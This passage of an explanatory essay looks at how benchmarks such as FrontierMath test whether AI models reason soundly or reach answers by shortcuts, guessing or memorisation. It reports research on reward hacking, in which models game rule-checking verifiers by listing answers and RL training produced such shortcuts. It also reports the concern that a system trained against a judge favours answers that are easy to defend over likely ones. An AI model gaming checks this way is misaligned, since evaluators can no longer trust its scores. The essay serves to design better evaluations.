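Process grading can penalize a correct but unfamiliar method. The Harvard referees generally avoided this. For example, ProofCouncil solved the problem on random differential equations using a different method from the human authors and proved a stronger result along the way. All three referees rated its proof essentially flawless.

An automatic judge with a reference proof can be less flexible. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), a judge compared AI proofs with published ones and reported errors in three that left out a case. The published proof covered that case, but the statement to be proved did not require it, and two experts overruled the judge. Reference solutions can also help. When Imran and Bulathwela took away Gemma's marking scheme, it wrongly flagged 25 percent of sound pupils, up from 18 percent, and found no more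 misconceptions. School problems, unlike research problems, have only a few sensible methods, so a marking scheme can list most of them.

Better graders would fix such mistakes but would not answer a second objection, that some reliable methods come with no argument to grade. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) discuss AI systems that argue for their answers before a judge. Suppose a system has to predict the next word of a document. It may have good grounds to expect one word, based on thousands of faint statistical patterns it can't put into words, but be able to argue more persuasively for another. If the judge rewards the argument, the system learns to give the answer that is easier to defend instead of the one more likely to be right. A strict grader of steps would likewise have given Ramanujan very little credit for most of his correct formulas.

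How much this matters depends on what the grade is for. A weather forecaster who is nearly always right can be trusted without an explanation, because each forecast can soon be checked against the weather. But a mathematician who claims a theorem needs a proof, because a formula that holds in every case anyone has checked may still fail far beyond that range.

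## Final-answer tests that unsound methods fail

Having experts read solutions is expensive, and automated readers miss many flaws in solutions with right answers. Test designers have therefore also tried to write questions that unsound methods get wrong, so that graders can keep checking only answers. The designers aim to lower b, the chance in the Bayes formula that unsound reasoning gives the right answer, while leaving sound solvers about as likely to succeed as before.

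### Removing the answer options

The simplest step is to stop offering answer options. Raman and colleagues gave 27 models questions from 15 benchmarks, with and without options. They report that models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher with options. This can't be true of OpenAI's o3, which scored 77 percent without options and so could gain at most 23 points.

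Random guessing accounts for only part of the gain from providing answer options. Among reasoning models, working out a rough answer and picking the nearest option explained only about 23 percent of the questions they got right with options and wrong without. Some of the help came from the options themselves. When Raman and colleagues hid the questions and showed only the options, one Qwen3 model still beat random guessing by 13 points.

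Adding harder wrong options did not reliably fix this. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general knowledge test MMLU, has ten options per question instead of four. Reasoning models still gained more from its options alone than other models gained from the options in MMLU.

Raman and colleagues also replaced one option in each question with "No other option is correct", which was the right choice a quarter of the time. A model that picks the most plausible option will then often be wrong. When the models worked on the question without options and then saw the altered ones, most scores fell by 2 to 15 points. One version of DeepSeek R1 chose the new option only 58 percent of the time when it was right. But the new option can act as a hint. When the models saw only the options, reasoning models chose it 56 percent of the time, apparently because they treated the question as a trick.

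Leaving out the answer options is safer, but many questions, such as those that begin "Which of the following", don't make sense without them. Filtering out such questions left only 7,130 of the 12,032 in MMLU-Pro.

### Answers that are hard to guess

FrontierMath's designers went further and asked for "guessproof" problems. When the benchmark launched, Slashdot reported that its answers were large numbers or complex mathematical objects. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and Epoch checks the result automatically.

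This rules out blind guessing but not guessing from a pattern. A solver who finds a formula that fits a few small cases can put a large number into it and get all 20 digits right without proving anything. Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* quotes project lead Elliot Glazer's early assessment that most of the "solutions" to problems in Tier 3, then the hardest group, came from "heuristic shortcuts rather than genuine mathematical understanding".

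Epoch added the harder Tier 4 in July 2025. According to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, models had solved only three of its 50 problems by then, and those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not fully justified. Models later solved two problems by the mathematician Jay Pantone validly, but with numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that another model apparently avoided much of the work on a problem by finding a 2011 preprint. The problem's author didn't know about the preprint and had meant to test a different skill, though finding the right paper is also useful in research.

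One problem worked as intended. Its author thought that models got it wrong because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. When he had tried to prove it in his own research, he found that the truth was more subtle. A tempting shortcut that leads to a wrong number protects a problem better than a long answer does. Such problems are hard to write because the author has to know of a case where a natural guess fails.

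In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem no model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Astra scored 97.6 percent, up from a best score of about 5 percent when the tier launched. The last problem was also by Pantone, who said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but Astra's solution was close to his own. So the tier no longer separates the best models, though at least one of its problems seems to have required the intended reasoning.

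When a problem takes many steps, grading by final answer also has the drawback of giving no credit for partial progress. Bartosz Naskręcki wrote a Tier 4 problem whose answer, a large whole number, comes at the end of seven steps. One of eleven attempts got it right and the other ten scored zero, although together the attempts covered most of the solution. If each step succeeded independently 71 percent of the time, all seven would succeed in about one of eleven attempts.

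The answer key can also be wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 of FrontierMath's 350 problems and removed 12 more, or 42 percent in all. A solver who reasoned soundly about one of the faulty problems could have been marked wrong.

### Changing the problem

A model that has memorized an answer will usually fail if someone changes the problem's numbers or conditions. Epoch AI once ran such a test by accident, when an error in the statement of a public FrontierMath problem meant that the published answer did not match the question. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that several models had been giving the right answer to the question as written, 281,718,171,540. A model that had only memorized the published answer would not have done that. In a more deliberate test, after GPT-5.2 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem by the topologist Joel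 Hass, he suggested a harder version, and the model solved that too. Both results suggest real ability, but they concern only two problems.

Changing what the question asks for can also help, because many questions ask for a number that keeps only part of the information in the result. Mang and colleagues' model found 9/20 instead of 7/22 but still gave the right final answer, because the question asked for the sum of the numerator and denominator, which is 29 for both fractions. Asking for 100 times the numerator plus the denominator would have given 920 instead of 722. The model that calculated ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as 3.318 would have given a wrong answer if the question had asked for the whole-number part of 1,000 times the sum. Neither change makes the problem harder for a solver that reasons soundly.

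Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, tried to defeat memorized methods on a larger scale. They wrote 150 problems and reworded those that resembled common exam questions. The best of 14 models scored 5.8 out of 10 on final answers. The best combined score, which gave 70 percent of the weight to the steps, was 5.14. The test had no matched problems in the usual exam style, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty came from the unfamiliar form. The score for steps also deducts points if a solution is much longer or shorter than the reference.

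Their example problem shows another risk of writing new questions. It gives the numbers 78, 2, 13, 91, 1 and 30, and asks for a calculation that makes 6 and earns as many points as possible. Each addition or subtraction earns one point, each multiplication or division earns two, and reaching 6 earns six more. The reference solution is

78 ÷ 2 ÷ 13 + (91 − 1) ÷ 30 = 6

which earns 14 points, and Zheng and colleagues state that this is the maximum. It isn't, because

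30 ÷ ((78 × 2 − 91) ÷ 13) × 1 = 6

earns 15. If each number may appear only once, 15 is the true maximum. Earning 16 would take five multiplications or divisions, and nothing could then cancel the factor of 7 in 91. The reference solution thus makes a mistake that AI models often make, finding a good candidate and declaring it the best. A model that made the same mistake would get full marks for its answer.

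Changed problems are most informative when results on them are compared with results on the originals. If a model solves 90 percent of the originals and 75 percent of equally difficult changed versions, at least 15 percentage points of its original score came from methods that fail on the changed versions. Changing the numbers usually exposes a memorized answer, but it doesn't always expose a false rule, such as cancelling shared digits in a fraction.

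### Renaming the trains

A test can sometimes expose a shortcut without a new question or even a new answer. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles in which the model has to find the simplest rule that explains why some trains go east and others west. In their example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good rule is that a train goes east if it has a red car.

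People can write the same rule in many ways, so a program can't grade a rule by comparing it with a reference. The usual check runs the rule and tests whether it gives every train the right direction. But a model can pass this check by listing the directions it was given. Helff and colleagues therefore run the same output again after changing only the names of the trains and cars.

| Model's output | Original names | train0 renamed t1, train1 renamed t2 |
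| --- | --- | --- |
| A train goes east if it has a red car | Passes | Passes |
| train0 goes east, train1 goes west | Passes | Fails, because it doesn't mention t1 |

An output counts as a shortcut if it passes with the original names and fails with the new ones. Some shortcuts were plain lists of trains. Others looked like rules, for example that a train goes east if it has this particular car, or that one, and so on for every eastbound train.

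Each model was tested on 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. Every column except the last gives results for the hardest level. The share that passes the usual check is the sum of the two columns before it.

| Model | Real rules | Shortcuts | Pass the usual check | Shortcuts at all levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% | 83 |
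| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% | 30% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3% | 5% | 13 |

The usual check would have ranked GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in its family, first on the hardest puzzles with a score of 77 percent, although it found a real rule for only 3 percent of them.

Helff and colleagues emphasize that GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts when given more computing time to reason. They report 0, 32 and 84 shortcuts at low, medium and high effort, though their breakdown for high effort adds up to 83. But the model also found real rules for many more of the 1,000 puzzles, rising from about 548 at low effort to 795 at high effort, so most of the improvement was genuine.

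Eight models that, as far as Helff and colleagues know, had not gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards took no shortcuts. But two OLMo-3 models that had gone through it took none either, so this alone doesn't show that the training causes shortcuts. A better test was to train two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the puzzles, changing only the check that determined the reward. One copy was rewarded for passing with the original names, and the other for passing with new names.

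The first copy's scores under the two checks rose together until about step 250. After that, its score with the original names kept rising while its score with new names leveled off. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. The second copy's gap stayed close to zero throughout. This is good evidence that the weaker check caused the shortcuts, though it comes from one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle.

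Renaming catches only methods that depend on names. In the example with two trains, the rule "a train goes east if it has no blue car" also passes both checks, but it gives a different direction from the red-car rule for a train with only green cars. A tester therefore needs new trains to check whether a rule extends beyond the original two. Few mathematics problems have names that a tester can change so freely, because the numbers usually matter.

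### Problems that nobody has solved

A model can't have memorized the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. Such a problem can still be easy to grade if its answer is an object whose properties a program can check. Epoch AI's *AI in math* summarizes a May 2026 argument by Greg Burnham that new reasoning benchmarks must give up at least one of text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading and human experts' advantage over models. Epoch's set of open problems keeps easy grading, but human experts haven't solved the problems either.

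One problem asked for a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. A program can quickly check all 222,778 pairs of rows, but no computer could try every grid. In August 2026 Epoch AI marked the problem as solved after a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution by three people and Claude.

Other checks give less certainty. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that some accept strong numerical evidence instead of proof. For example, a program might have to factor certain large numbers faster than any known method could. Success would show that its method is reliable on those numbers, but not that anyone can prove it always works.

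Epoch tests each checking program on variants of the problem with known solutions, but has still removed two problems because their programs couldn't recognize correct solutions well enough. The format also excludes much of mathematics, since a program usually can't confirm that an object doesn't exist. Epoch estimates that between 10 and 40 percent of its problems have no solution that its programs could accept, so a model that fails to solve a problem may still have reasoned well.

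### Making wrong answers cost something

FrontierMath gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs t points. A guess with probability q of being right then earns q − (1 − q)t points on average, which is more than the zero for a blank only if

q > t/(1 + t)

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above |
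| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The penalty of 1/3 is the traditional correction for guessing on four-option questions.

Suppose one model can derive the answers to 40 of 100 questions and guesses at the other 60, with a 20 percent chance of being right each time. Another derives 45 and leaves the rest blank. Under FrontierMath's rule, the first model wins by 52 points to 45. If a wrong answer loses one point, the first model's 48 wrong answers reduce its score to 4. If it stopped guessing, it would score 40, still below the second model's 45.

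Penalties for wrong answers deter guessing only if a model can identify which of its answers are guesses. Suppose a right answer earns one point and a blank earns zero. A model that is 90 percent sure of a remembered formula should still use it unless a wrong answer loses more than nine points. When shortcuts succeed as often as derivations, as they did for Claude Opus 4.7, no penalty will separate them. Very large penalties also discourage answers from sound solvers, who also make mistakes. If a wrong answer loses 19 points, a solver with a 95 percent chance of being right gains nothing on average by answering.

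### Many variants or a few careful readings

Suppose a tester has $1,000 to find out whether a model reasons soundly about one type of problem. Running Helff and colleagues' 1,000 puzzles cost $28 for GPT-5 mini at high effort and $103 for GPT-5. The tester could therefore afford to run 1,000 variants if a program can generate them and their answers for the remaining $900 or so. If an expert charges $100 to read a solution, the tester could instead pay for ten readings.

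Assume that careless mistakes make 5 percent of otherwise correct answers wrong, whatever the method, and that the expert always recognizes unsound reasoning.

| Model's method | Wrong answers in 1,000 variants | Flawed solutions in ten readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always sound | 50 | 0 |
| A false rule that fails on 20% of variants | 240 | 10 |
| A false rule that fails on 1% of variants | 60 | 10 |
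| A false rule that never fails on these variants | 50 | 10 |
| Sound, except for a wrong guess on one variant in 50 | 69 | Usually 0 |

The first count typically varies by about 7 in either direction by chance, so 240 wrong answers are clearly more than bad luck and 69 are suspicious, but 60 could easily be bad luck. The variants are more useful for detecting rare failures, since ten readings have an 82 percent chance of missing all the occasional guesses in the last row. Readings are more useful when a flaw runs through all of a model's work, especially if the variants seldom or never trigger it. The tester can also see from the readings what the flaw is, while 240 wrong answers could come from a false rule or from a sound but very careless solver.

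Real experts miss some flaws, and a model's written steps may not reflect how it found the answer, so the figures in the last column are optimistic. The comparison hardly applies to research problems, because the Harvard referees spent about a day and a half on each solution and usually nobody can generate 1,000 research problems with known answers.

Where both methods are possible, it makes sense to start by reading a few solutions. Once a reader sees which false rule a solver is using, a single well-chosen variant, like the follow-up questions Imran and Bulathwela propose for pupils, may be enough to expose it.
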